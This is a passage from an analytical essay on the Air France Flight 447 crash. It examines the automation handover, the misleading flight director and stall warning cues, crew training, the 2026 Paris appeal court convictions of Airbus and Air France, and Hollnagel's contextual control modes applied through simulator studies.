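| 2:10:05 to 2:10:51 | No stated goal | Pilot monitoring, mostly diagnosing the failure | Pilot monitoring, for about 12 seconds | Pilot flying, with thrust locked at first |
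| 2:10:51 to 2:11:42 | No stated goal | Pilot monitoring, trying to reach the captain | Perhaps the flight director | Pilot flying, with automatic trim |
| 2:11:42 to 2:14:28 | Regaining control, with no agreed way to do it | All three pilots, without finding the cause | No agreed values | Mostly the pilot flying |

When the autopilot disconnected, the crew had to take over the tracking and also choose a new target. They could no longer fly to Mach 0.80 because they could not trust their speed readings. Without a reliable speed reading, a crew can keep the aircraft flying safely by holding a known pitch angle and thrust setting. Airbus had a procedure that listed both, and at this altitude it called for a pitch of 5 degrees. Nobody on Flight 447 named a pitch angle or an altitude to hold, and the BEA could not determine what the pilot flying was aiming for.

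### A list of consequences without the cause

The A330's central warning display, ECAM, lists failures and often the actions to take. Pilots learn to get the flight path under control first and then read ECAM. On Flight 447 it showed, among other things, that the autopilot and autothrust were off and that the aircraft was in alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. No message indicated that the speed measurements disagreed.

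The equipment had the information needed for such a message. The flight control computers run a check designed to detect blockage of several Pitot probes, and this check triggered the change to alternate law. The aircraft also automatically sent failure messages to the airline. Three hours after the crash, an Air France maintenance officer who had seen them said the problem seemed to be in the Pitot probes.

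Flight 447 is the clearest example among these accidents of a lower loop handing its work back without an explanation. The automation detected that its data were bad and stopped using them, unlike the autothrottle on Turkish 1951, which kept acting on a false height. That was reasonable, but it left the pilots with the same bad data.

The crew identified the lost speeds within 11 seconds, which is a reason not to put much weight on the missing message. A message naming the speed failure would have repeated what the pilot monitoring had just said, though the crew could still have learned from it that this failure explained the others. The BEA thinks the crew may have seen the lost speeds as one fault among many in a much more complex problem. It fits that view that the pilot monitoring changed not only the speed source but also the source of the attitude information, which had not failed.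 A crew that knew its attitude display was sound could have used it to fly at 5 degrees of pitch.

The procedure was also hard to select without a diagnosis. Air France's emergency manoeuvre for doubtful airspeed applied only if the failure dangerously affected the flight. Pilots had practised it at low altitude and tended to associate it with avoiding the ground. The BEA says such procedures generally assume that a crew will first control the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then look up the response. On this flight the first step failed, which made the others impossible. A procedure for an unexplained disconnection would avoid some of this difficulty if its first actions were the same whatever the cause.

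### Flight director bars that returned in another mode

The flight director needs at least two speed sources that agree. When it lost them, its guidance bars disappeared from the displays. The bars came back by themselves when two sources agreed again for about a second. A disconnected autopilot or autothrust stays off until a pilot presses a button, but the flight director had no such safeguard. The procedure for unreliable speed requires pilots to switch the flight director off, but this crew did not.

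The BEA recalculated what the bars were showing in the first minute and a half:

| When the bars were visible | What they guided the pilot to do |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

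When the flight director's bars reappeared at 2:10:26, it was in vertical speed mode, with a target close to the aircraft's existing rate of climb, although nobody had asked for a climb. This was an indirect mode change. The new mode appeared on the annunciator, but neither pilot called it out. The bars looked the same as before, and the pilots could have taken their return as a sign that the system had recovered and its guidance was valid.

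The last period in the table covers almost all of the 54-second stall warning. The correct response to the warning was to lower the nose, but the bars indicated that it should stay up. At times they indicated a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which is also the pitch that pilots memorize for a stall warning just after takeoff. This match could have made a wrong action look right to a pilot under pressure.

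The BEA considers it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars, because the aircraft's pitch stayed close to the pitch they indicated. But on average the actual pitch was slightly higher, so the bars do not account for all of the nose-up input. They also cannot explain the first sharp pull, because they were not displayed for most of those ten seconds. They probably discouraged a recovery that the crew might otherwise have attempted.

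### A stall warning that rewarded the wrong action

The A330's stall warning depends on vanes that measure the angle of attack, and the vanes need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. So the designers made the system treat all angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings, but it also silences valid ones in a deep enough stall.

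The measured speed fell that low because the air was now meeting the probes from far below. The aircraft was still moving much faster than that. At the end of the recording, its ground speed was 107 knots and it was falling at about 108 knots, so it was moving at roughly 150 knots along its path.

As a result, the stall warning gave reversed feedback. When the pilot flying pulled back, the angle of attack increased, the measured speed dropped below 60 knots and the warning stopped. Pushing forward reduced the angle and made the readings valid again, so the warning came back. Pushing forward was the right action, but the warning made it seem to be causing the stall. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped again.

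After the captain sat down to make sense of the situation, he heard only this intermittent warning. The earlier, continuous warning was evidence of a stall for anyone who had been in the cockpit throughout. But the reversal began only after the copilots had gone 54 seconds without responding to that warning, so it cannot explain why they didn't respond.

Some of the reasons concern what the pilots could hear and see. An alert for leaving the selected altitude had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long warning began. At 2:10:47 a pilot pressed an illuminated button that cancelled a different alert. The unlit button next to it would have stopped the altitude alert. Studies cited by the BEA suggest that people with a heavy visual workload can fail to notice even loud warnings. The mark that shows the stall speed on the display had also disappeared, because it depended on the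 rejected speed data.

The two short stall warnings at the start had probably made the long one less credible. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, and the false low speeds briefly raised that angle from a few degrees to about 10. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted two seconds longer and that another should have followed. The blocked probes had cut short a genuine warning, which could make it sound like a false alarm.

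Alternate law also removed a physical cue that a stall is approaching. In many aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up as the speed falls, but the A330 in alternate law does not require this. The pilots cannot easily see each other's stick movements, especially at night, so these do not replace the missing cue.

### How much of it was mode confusion?

The autopilot's disconnection was an automation surprise without mode confusion. Both pilots knew from the alarm that the autopilot was off, and the pilot flying took over at once, but they did not know why it had disconnected.

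The pilot flying may have been confused about the control law later. Pilots commonly believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only in normal law. The pilot monitoring had read out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have heard it or realised what it meant. If so, full thrust with the nose up was a mode error, because it would have been much safer in normal law. But a pilot who knew the control law would have done the same thing if he simply applied the takeoff response to a stall at 37,500 feet.

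The case for confusion about the flight director is stronger. It had changed mode without a command, nobody called out the change, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed its bars would help hold the cruising altitude. Nothing the pilot said confirms this, so investigators had to infer it from stick movements and a recalculated display.

Neither possibility explains why the pilot flying began pulling back on the sidestick within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. Mode confusion may have made it harder to escape from the climb and stall, but the trouble began when the autopilot handed control to the pilots, which both noticed.

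### What other crews had done

Other crews had survived the same unexplained handover. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate, though in one case the change of law was temporary. The stall warning sounded in nine.

None of these crews appears to have carried out the unreliable speed procedure, and four did not correctly identify the problem. Even so, the crews generally kept the altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents after a stall warning, the largest of 3,500 feet. They managed by prioritizing the flight path and keeping roughly the cruise attitude, or by descending, and all eventually got the autopilot and autothrust back.

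A simulation of Flight 447 suggests that this would have worked there too, at least at first. With no input from the pilot flying, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little over the first 49 seconds. To survive that period, the crew needed only to correct the roll gently and leave the pitch almost alone, which they could have done without understanding the failure.

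So the missing diagnosis could not have caused the accident by itself. But the comparison does not show that it was harmless, because the earlier events had also pushed crews close to the limits of what they could reliably do. The BEA compared reports and statements from 17 similar events and found that crews had difficulty analyzing the situation and rarely turned to the procedure. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the other information they could see.

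One earlier crew had reacted much more like the pilots of Flight 447. In 2003 a TAM A330 lost at least two speed sources at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing forward strongly, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The first reaction on Flight 447 therefore had a precedent, but on that flight the nose-up input continued and the response to the stall warning made it worse.

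### Startle and training

The BEA attributes the pilot's violent first inputs to startle and a lack of practice at high altitude. The autopilot disconnected suddenly, at night, after he had been worrying about the weather for some time. The BEA considers surprise in the first three seconds a natural reaction for any crew.

Startle is a good explanation for a sharp pull on the stick, but a weaker one for a climb that lasted most of a minute. The BEA agrees and offers several possible reasons why the climb continued. The roll may have taken all of the pilot flying's attention, or the pilot may have been carrying out, more or less consciously, the earlier plan to climb. The investigators ruled out a badly adjusted seat but could not choose between the psychological explanations.

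The evidence about training is stronger. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the unreliable speed procedure there. They had done their stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with a response prepared. In cruise at Mach 0.8, increasing the angle of attack by only about 1.5 degrees sets off the warning. Their simulator session on unreliable speed had not required them to interpret a flood of failure messages.

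The layered reading depends on this explanation more than it competes with it, because a handover is safe only if the person receiving the work can do it. The list of five breakdowns leaves out the large stick movements, which were a fault within the tracking loop itself. Airline pilots did almost no hand flying at high altitude, so this is also an extreme case of Bainbridge's irony.

The two explanations suggest different remedies, and both are worth having because each has limits. Better training would have helped the pilot flying keep the aircraft steady, but the BEA notes that simulators cannot reproduce every combination of failures or the surprise of a real one. A clearer message would have helped the pilot monitoring, but not necessarily in the two or three seconds before the pilot flying first pulled back on the sidestick. By the time the pilot monitoring had read it, the aircraft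 would already have been climbing.

### Lost awareness and organizational limits

Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, argue that it was the system made up of the crew, the cockpit and the aircraft that lost situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on), and that it is a mistake to attribute the loss to the pilots. They use a theory of distributed situation awareness, in which people and equipment each hold part of the relevant information and have to exchange it.

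This fits the blocked probes very well. The flight control computers had detected the blockage and the pilots had noticed the missing speeds, but nothing connected the two. Both this account and the layered reading look at what passes between the parts of a joint system, but they differ on the second minute. By about 2:11:06 all the speed displays were correct, the stall warning was sounding and the pilot monitoring had already observed the climb. Much of the necessary information was in the cockpit, but nobody had used it to choose a pitch to hold. In a theory about exchanging information, this can be described as a failure to share or interpret it. ECOM also identifies a particular loop that had no target, which is more useful to tell a crew because they can set a target before they understand the failure.

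Organizations keep operations safe by setting limits and making work predictable. In *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) argue that these measures can gradually reduce people's ability to handle disturbances, so a very safe system may be fragile in unusual conditions. On Flight 447, a fairly minor breach of a technical limit led to a cascade of other breaches, both human and technological.

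The history of the probes supports looking beyond the cockpit. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators all knew that ice crystals could block them. They concentrated on replacing the probes and assumed that the existing procedure would handle any remaining failures, without noticing that crews were not using it. Air France modified its first aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. Four loops drawn around the flight deck leave all this out. But the argument about organizational limits explains why many crews were vulnerable better than it explains why this one stalled when others had not.

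Nancy Leveson's systems approach, which she and the airline captain Shem Malmquist have used to analyse accidents, covers both levels. It treats an accident as a failure of control in a structure that runs from regulators and manufacturers down to pilots and machines. Each controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and the analyst asks why that model was wrong or why an unsafe action seemed reasonable at the time. For Flight 447, the analyst would examine the speed displays, the stall warning and the regulators' belief that crews would use the procedure. This approach handles decisions made years before the flight more easily than ECOM does, but ECOM divides the work inside the cockpit more finely, which makes the missing pitch target easier to see.

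### The convictions of Airbus and Air France

French investigating judges dropped the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal ruling in 2021 sent it to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but found no indisputable causal link with the accident (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The prosecution appealed, and on May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

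The first fault that the court lists against Airbus in *Les fautes retenues* (2026) concerns the warning display. The court found that a general message in the first seconds of the failure, explaining its origin, would have allowed the crew to react properly, and that Airbus should have added one after the first incidents involving three Pitot probes. It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, underestimating the seriousness of the probe failures and being slow to inform airlines. It faulted Air France for inadequate training and for not making proper use of its own crews' reports from 2008 and 2009.

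The court went further than the BEA on the display. The BEA treats the missing information as one of several factors that could explain the crew's actions. The earlier incidents partly support the BEA's caution, since even crews who recognised a speed problem did not use the procedure. A message naming the cause would have made the right response more likely, but no one can test how this crew would have reacted.

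The court and the BEA also differ on when the aircraft became unrecoverable. The court cites experts who believed it could still be recovered at 35,000 feet. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, at about that height. If the court's experts are right, the reversed stall warning matters more than the BEA's account implies, because it began while recovery was still possible.

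Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash, which would have broken the chain of causation, but the court rejected this. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had not considered the causal chain within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). AFP quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This finding concerns criminal liability and does not mean that the pilots' inputs played no part. In its list of faults, the court described each as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that made the deaths possible.

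Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). Airbus announced that it would ask the Court of Cassation to review the legal questions in the case (*AF447 Flight*, 2026).

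## Scrambled control: when action no longer follows a plan

In the last minutes of Flight 447, the pilots wanted to regain control but had no agreed way of doing so. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model (COCOM), which he published in 1993 and later revised with Woods, describes how orderly people's actions are. Its four control modes are strategic, tactical, opportunistic and scrambled, and they are unrelated to the automation's modes, such as VNAV PTH. The four loops of ECOM show which parts of the work a crew is doing, and the control mode shows how well organised that work is.

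### The four control modes

Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, give Hollnagel and Woods's criteria for the modes:

| Control mode | Number of goals | Time that seems available | Evaluation of outcomes | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
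| Opportunistic | One or two that compete | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

Suppose an air traffic controller offers a crew a new runway shortly before landing. In strategic control, the pilots compare the two runways, predict how the weather will change and decide what to do if they have to abandon the landing. In tactical control, they follow their usual procedure for a changed approach. In opportunistic control, they deal with whatever is most noticeable, perhaps an alert and then a radio call. In scrambled control, they press buttons without a clear idea of what each press should achieve, and do not wait to see whether it worked.

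The modes are regions on a continuous scale, and a higher one is not always better. In 1993 Hollnagel called strategic control the ideal. According to Lindbom and colleagues, he and Woods later avoided ranking the modes and said that the right one depends on the context. A pilot who hears "pull up" from the ground proximity warning should act from habit. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues point out in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* that opportunistic control can also be a sensible way to explore an unfamiliar problem.

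Time is the most important of the four criteria, and Lindbom and colleagues explain how the others depend on it. People who are short of time look for less information and may take the first acceptable option, if they find one at all. They drop all but the most basic goal, such as staying alive. An alarm can also distract them from their task because they have no time to work out whether it matters.

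Control depends on how much time people think they have, which can differ from how much they actually have. US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds in 2009 and lost thrust in both engines. Its crew had about three and a half minutes before landing on the Hudson River, less time than the pilots of Flight 447 had after their autopilot disconnected. Everyone on Flight 1549 survived. The comparison is loose, because the Hudson crew knew at once what had failed.

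Perceived time is also hard to measure. Lindbom and colleagues classed it as unobservable and asked about it in questionnaires. After a fatal accident, an analyst has to infer it from what the pilots did and said. The reasoning is circular if the analyst infers from disorderly behaviour that time seemed short, and then uses that perceived shortage to explain the disorder.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the time limit themselves. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues gave 16 students 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to repair the flight schedule of a small imaginary airline after a disruption. The students then rated their own control mode. They reported significantly less orderly control with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18. This supports the link between time and control mode, though the ratings did not rise steadily with time.

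### How control collapses

A crew keeps up with events as long as

time to evaluate + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

A surprise can upset this balance and start a vicious circle:

1. The crew has to work out what has happened before choosing what to do, so evaluation takes longer than usual.
2. To catch up, the pilots check less. They may look at only one instrument, or start a new action before seeing the result of the last one.
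3. With less checking, they make more wrong or badly timed actions.
4. These actions cause new events, such as an alarm or a change in the flight path. The crew did not expect these either, so they are further surprises.
5. The pilots now have more to evaluate, and the aircraft may be closer to a dangerous limit, which leaves them less time. They cut back on checking again, and the cycle continues from step 2.

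The first minute of the Flight 447 emergency fits this sequence. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed so steeply that it quickly lost speed. This led to the long stall warning, which the crew also had to make sense of. The BEA notes that every passing second called for a more decisive correction, so the task got harder as time ran out.

The circle can be broken, and experimental teams often did so. Stanton and colleagues had 24 teams of four people run a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each person controlled one area, where demand could change without warning, and the team did best by coordinating its changes. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned a control mode to each minute. A second researcher coded three of the recordings independently, and the two sets of codes agreed well, with a correlation of 0.79. The teams changed control mode 280 times,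 and 275 of these changes were between neighbouring modes:

| Neighbouring modes | Moves down | Moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |

In the other five changes, teams skipped a mode on the way down. They moved up almost as often as down, and did not gradually get worse over the hour. So a team that enters scrambled control will not necessarily stay there.

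The finding that teams move one step at a time is less certain, because the coder was one of the researchers testing that prediction and because a gas network changes slowly. Coding by the minute would also be too coarse for Flight 447, since it would divide everything after the autopilot disconnected into only four or five periods.

### Why buying time comes first

According to Stanton and colleagues, control returns by the same process in reverse. A correct action brings the goal closer, so the time available seems to increase, and people can evaluate the next action more carefully. All 45 exits from scrambled control in their experiment led to opportunistic control. This suggests that a crew in scrambled control should first take one simple action whose effect it can see, and make a new plan later.

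The best first action is often one that gives the crew more time, because they can usually take it without knowing what is wrong. Pilots can level off, fly a holding pattern or ask the controller for a longer route. They can also save time by handing some of the work to each other or to an autopilot that is still reliable. The better crews in Woltjer and colleagues' simulator study gained time in such ways. On Flight 447, keeping roughly the cruise pitch would have given the crew more time in the first minute.

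Trying to gain time stops working once no safe holding action is left. After Flight 447 stalled, keeping the nose where it was would have kept the aircraft stalled. At 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, it was less than three and a half minutes from the sea. The pilots could gain time only by lowering the nose far enough to end the stall, which they were unlikely to do without first recognising the stall.

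Recovery also depends on feedback that shows whether an action was correct. In Stanton and colleagues' account, a sense of progress restores control. On Flight 447, the reversed stall warning made lowering the nose look like a mistake, so the correct action could not give the crew that sense of progress.

A crew can also attempt too much planning too soon. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 people play an air traffic control game in three sessions at four levels of difficulty. The participants answered questionnaires about their control mode and how much mental capacity they felt they had to spare. People who felt they had more spare capacity used more planful control modes. Experience increased this feeling, and harder tasks affected control mode by reducing it.

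Planful control was associated with better performance when the task was complex and people felt they had capacity to spare, but performance fell when people chose it despite feeling short of capacity. For an overloaded crew, this favours a simple memorised action, such as setting a known pitch and thrust, over immediately trying to diagnose everything.

Kim and colleagues say the evidence for COCOM's mechanisms is still limited. Their own study does not fully establish cause and effect, because participants chose their control modes and someone who is doing badly may also feel short of capacity. The results of Feigh and colleagues broadly agree with theirs but are mixed. Many of the poor solutions came from students who said they had worked tactically with only 3 minutes, which looks like overambition. But others came from students who reported tactical control with 13 minutes, and lack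 of time explains those less convincingly.

### Losing the higher loops

When pilots take over by hand in an emergency, the four control modes roughly match the four loops, so that a strategic crew has all of them and a scrambled crew has only tracking left. Tracking continues because its feedback is immediate. The wings tilt and the pilot moves the stick. Choosing a pitch to hold or planning a descent requires a pause and usually a conversation, and people who are short of time are likely to skip both. The pilot can therefore keep moving the stick when nobody has set a target.

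Research on stress gives another reason to expect this. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the Compensatory Control Model, in which people respond to excessive demands by putting more effort into their main task. This can protect the main task for a while, but less central tasks suffer. Attention narrows, people rely on mental shortcuts, and teamwork may break down. On Flight 447, the main task for the pilot flying appears to have been keeping the wings level. The BEA thinks handling the aircraft probably took all his attention just after the long stall warning began.

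But the modes don't match the loops exactly. Woltjer and colleagues rated control as partly scrambled in one simulator crew that talked at length without acting. So a crew can still be spending time on the higher loops when its work there becomes disorganized.

Tracking can also be orderly when the loops above it are not. The BEA thinks the pilot flying was probably following the flight director's bars during the long stall warning. If so, he was tracking fairly accurately, but towards a target that neither pilot had chosen. Giving the whole crew a single control mode for that minute would obscure this, so it is better to specify which loops had become disorderly.

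### Were the actions on Flight 447 random?

Flight 447 meets some of the criteria for scrambled control much better than others:

| Criterion | Evidence from Flight 447 | Closest control mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | Level wings, then regaining control | Scrambled or opportunistic |
| Time that seemed available | Repeated calls to the captain, and stress in the voice of the pilot monitoring | Probably scrambled |
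| Evaluation of outcomes | No comment on the stall warning from either copilot | Scrambled |
| Basis for the next action | Responses to several different cues | Opportunistic |

The BEA concluded that the pilot flying was trying to control the roll with his early inputs, even though they went almost from stop to stop and are the most obvious candidates for random action. It also concluded that the size of these inputs kept the roll going. After the change to alternate law, the stick acted more directly on roll than he was used to. His response resembles that of Bainbridge's novice plant operator, who has an aim and responds to feedback but corrects too much, and so swings back and forth around the target.

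The contradictory changes in thrust also had reasons behind them. The BEA interprets the full thrust, and the later idle thrust and attempt to extend the speed brakes, as a mix of responses to two opposite problems, a stall and excessive speed. Theory lessons had taught pilots to fear both, and many wrongly associated the shaking that comes before a stall with flying too fast. Switching between two explanations as different cues become noticeable is typical of opportunistic control.

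The exchange of controls at 2:11:37 looks more scrambled. The pilot flying had just said that he had no control of the aircraft at all. The pilot monitoring said "controls to the left", took priority for his stick and moved it to its left stop twice. The pilot flying took priority back at once without a word. The BEA could not explain the takeover, but saw it as a sign that the division of work had broken down.

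The nose-up input is the hardest to call random because the pilot flying kept returning to it, although he pushed forward several times. Random inputs would have varied more. The pattern is better described as fixation, in which a person persists with one response or explanation despite evidence against it.

Randomness is also difficult to judge from outside. Feigh and colleagues quote Hollnagel's 1993 definition of scrambled control, in which the next action is "completely unpredictable or random". But an action can be unpredictable to other people without being random, because it may have a reason they cannot see. The captain, returning in the middle of the stall, could hardly have predicted the next stick movement, yet investigators with months to study the recorders found a plausible reason for most of the movements. If having a plausible reason is enough to rule out scrambled control,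 investigators may never find a case of it.

A better criterion might be whether people's actions depend on the results of their previous ones. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers a way to state this. Let A be the next action and O the outcome of the last one. H(A) measures how uncertain an observer is about the next action, and H(A|O) measures how uncertain the observer remains after learning the outcome. The dependence between them is

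I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A|O)

If a pilot acts at random, H(A) is large, but knowing the outcome does not reduce it, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero if a pilot always pulls back, because H(A) is already zero. Random action and complete fixation are therefore alike in that neither responds to results. COCOM covers this under "rudimentary" evaluation, which seems a more useful criterion than randomness.

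The two still need different remedies. A pilot who tries one thing after another needs a single target to hold, while a fixated pilot needs someone to question the current action. The revised criterion also does not fully fit Flight 447. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently pulled back because the stall warning had returned, so he was responding to the result of his last action, although that result was misleading.

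### One pilot, the crew or the whole system

Researchers have applied COCOM at different scales. Feigh and colleagues and Kim and colleagues studied individuals, while Stanton and colleagues rated teams. Lindbom and colleagues tested their method on fire officers managing simulated accidents. They had team members answer a questionnaire individually and then complete one together, because they wanted to assess the team as a whole. Woltjer and colleagues rated the pilots and automation as a joint system.

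The scale matters because a crew can be disorganized even when each pilot is acting in an orderly way. On Flight 447 the two copilots initially divided the work sensibly, with one flying and the other dealing with the failure. But except when the pilot monitoring intervened about the climb, neither clearly told the other his goal. The captain had left the pilot flying in charge, but the pilot monitoring quickly took the lead after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody announced the change. Near the end, both pilots were moving their sticks at once. The A330 adds the two inputs together unless one pilot takes priority, so the aircraft could receive a command that neither pilot intended.

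Cherry (2025), in *Authority, Emotion, and Communication Breakdown*, traces this loss of coordination through the transcript of the cockpit recording. Cherry divides the event into three phases (incident, emergency and crisis) and finds that the crew briefly regained stability several times before coordination broke down again. The pilots' control inputs did not match what they had agreed aloud, transfers of authority were ambiguous, and the pilots increasingly struggled to regulate their emotions. These problems compounded one another until the breakdown became irreversible in the last phase.

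This uneven course fits COCOM's mechanism of collapse and recovery better than a single fall into scrambled control would. The flight data show one moment of stability at about 2:10:49, soon after the pilot monitoring told the pilot flying to descend. It might have lasted if the crew had then agreed on a pitch to hold. A transcript is weaker evidence of what each pilot was thinking, especially when a pilot says little because he is concentrating on flying.

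The BEA connects the crew's "willing but chaotic cooperation" with a loss of mental control of the situation, followed by a loss of physical control of the aircraft. This sequence is convincing for the stall but less so for the initial climb, because the pilot flying began pulling back within seconds, while the division of work was still sound. Poor coordination helps explain why the crew did not permanently correct the climb, but not why it started.

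"Scrambled" therefore describes the crew of Flight 447 better than it does the pilot flying. Applying it to the joint system is less helpful, because that would hide the difference between pilots who had no common plan and equipment that worked as its designers had specified. The flight director came back with an inappropriate target and the stall warning kept stopping and starting, which added to the disorder, but both were following fixed rules. The automatic trim also responded consistently to the pilot's nose-up commands.

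### Startle, surprise and panic

Accident reports and news stories often use "startle", "surprise" and "panic" for the same moments. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is the response to an event that contradicts what someone expected, and it can come slowly and quietly. Panic is fear strong enough to take over a person's behaviour. Scrambled control refers to the pattern of people's actions, whatever they are feeling.

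Any of these can lead to scrambled control, but it can also occur without startle. Stanton and colleagues describe scrambled behaviour as impulsive or even panicky, yet their teams entered scrambled control 47 times while balancing a gas network, a task unlikely to startle anyone. Startle also need not lead to scrambled control. The crew of the TAM A330 that lost its speed readings in 2003 also pulled back hard at first, but then pushed forward in response to the stall warning.

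Flight 447 probably involved both startle and surprise. The BEA inferred startle from the circumstances and the pilots' first inputs, since nobody could measure their bodily reactions. Startle usually passes within seconds, but surprise can last as long as the event remains unexplained, which for this crew was the rest of the flight. The evidence for panic is weaker. The BEA describes strong emotion and stress, but the pilots were still making coherent remarks late in the descent. Less than a minute before impact, the pilot flying noted that they were approaching 10,000 feet and then told his colleague to take the controls.

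Stress and lack of time are also separate, though they often occur together. *Stressed and rushed?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, describes an experiment in which 42 people made decisions under the kind of stress that precedes a job interview. Stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions, but stress combined with time pressure did. The participants were not pilots, and an interview is much less frightening than a stall at night. Still, the result supports COCOM's emphasis on time and suggests that a frightened crew may decide well if it can slow events down.

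Ordinary simulator training prepares pilots poorly for this. The BEA points out that pilots expect the failures in training, so they do not learn how a sudden stall warning affects them or what reflex movements they might make. Woltjer and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Casner and others in which airline pilots faced abnormal events they had trained for, but at unexpected moments and in unfamiliar forms. Many had difficulty, and their responses varied widely. The study suggests that pilots can memorise a response to a particular exercise without being able to use it when the same problem surprises them.

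Training can address startle, surprise and scrambled control separately. To prepare for startle, pilots can practise making small control inputs, or none, in the first seconds when the aircraft is still stable. They can experience surprise through exercises with unannounced, ambiguous failures. For scrambled control, they can rehearse gaining time and saying aloud what they are trying to hold, so the other pilot can notice when the aircraft is doing something else.

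## What simulator studies show about the layered model

An analyst who applies the four loops to an accident already knows how the flight ended, but researchers using a simulator can put several crews through the same failures and compare those that cope with those that struggle. Woltjer and colleagues did this in two experiments with airline crews, as part of Man4Gen, a European project on how pilots keep control of highly automated aircraft. They analysed 12 crews in a Boeing 747-400 scenario and 10 in an Airbus A330 scenario, using a full-flight research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

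### A bird strike on a Boeing 747

The first scenario began near the end of a long-haul flight and contained three surprises:

1. On the final approach, the wind increased and shifted. Visibility was also too poor to land, so every crew had to abandon the landing and climb.
2. During the climb, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and the crew had to steer by hand.
3. Birds then hit the aircraft. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 began to surge, meaning that the airflow through them kept breaking down. They ran steadily again only when the crew reduced their thrust.

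After that, the pilots could return to land at once or stay in the air to work out what was wrong.

The autopilot failure caused little trouble. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off, and the others noticed the failure fairly quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how crews organise their work after a surprise than about mode confusion.

The researchers transcribed the recordings and assigned each activity by the pilots or the automation to one of the four loops. Three raters developed the coding rules using data from two crews and refined the rules until all three agreed completely. Two of the raters also assigned crews a control mode for each part of the flight. They relied mainly on the usual criteria except the number of goals, which was hard to define.

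Three industry experts scored the crews separately. They had a list of desirable actions and decisions, seven for managing the engines and eight for the second approach, and a crew's score was the percentage it carried out. Woltjer and colleagues compared the two assessments for nine crews:

| Crew | Control mode, engines | Score | Control mode, second approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
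| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
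| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crews with more orderly control generally scored higher, with some exceptions. Crew 8 acted quickly on the engines with little discussion, yet scored as well as crew 10, which evaluated everything in detail.

The researchers labelled crew 1's handling of the engines "evaluation, action, evaluation, action". Its pilots assessed the engines, acted, and assessed them again before the next step, so observations kept moving up through the loops and decisions kept moving down. The researchers labelled crew 5's handling "discussion and inaction". Its pilots talked at length about the engines without settling what state they were in or what to do, and then had too little time to act. This breakdown between loops was a missing message, because the crew's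 monitoring produced no task for the regulating loop to carry out.

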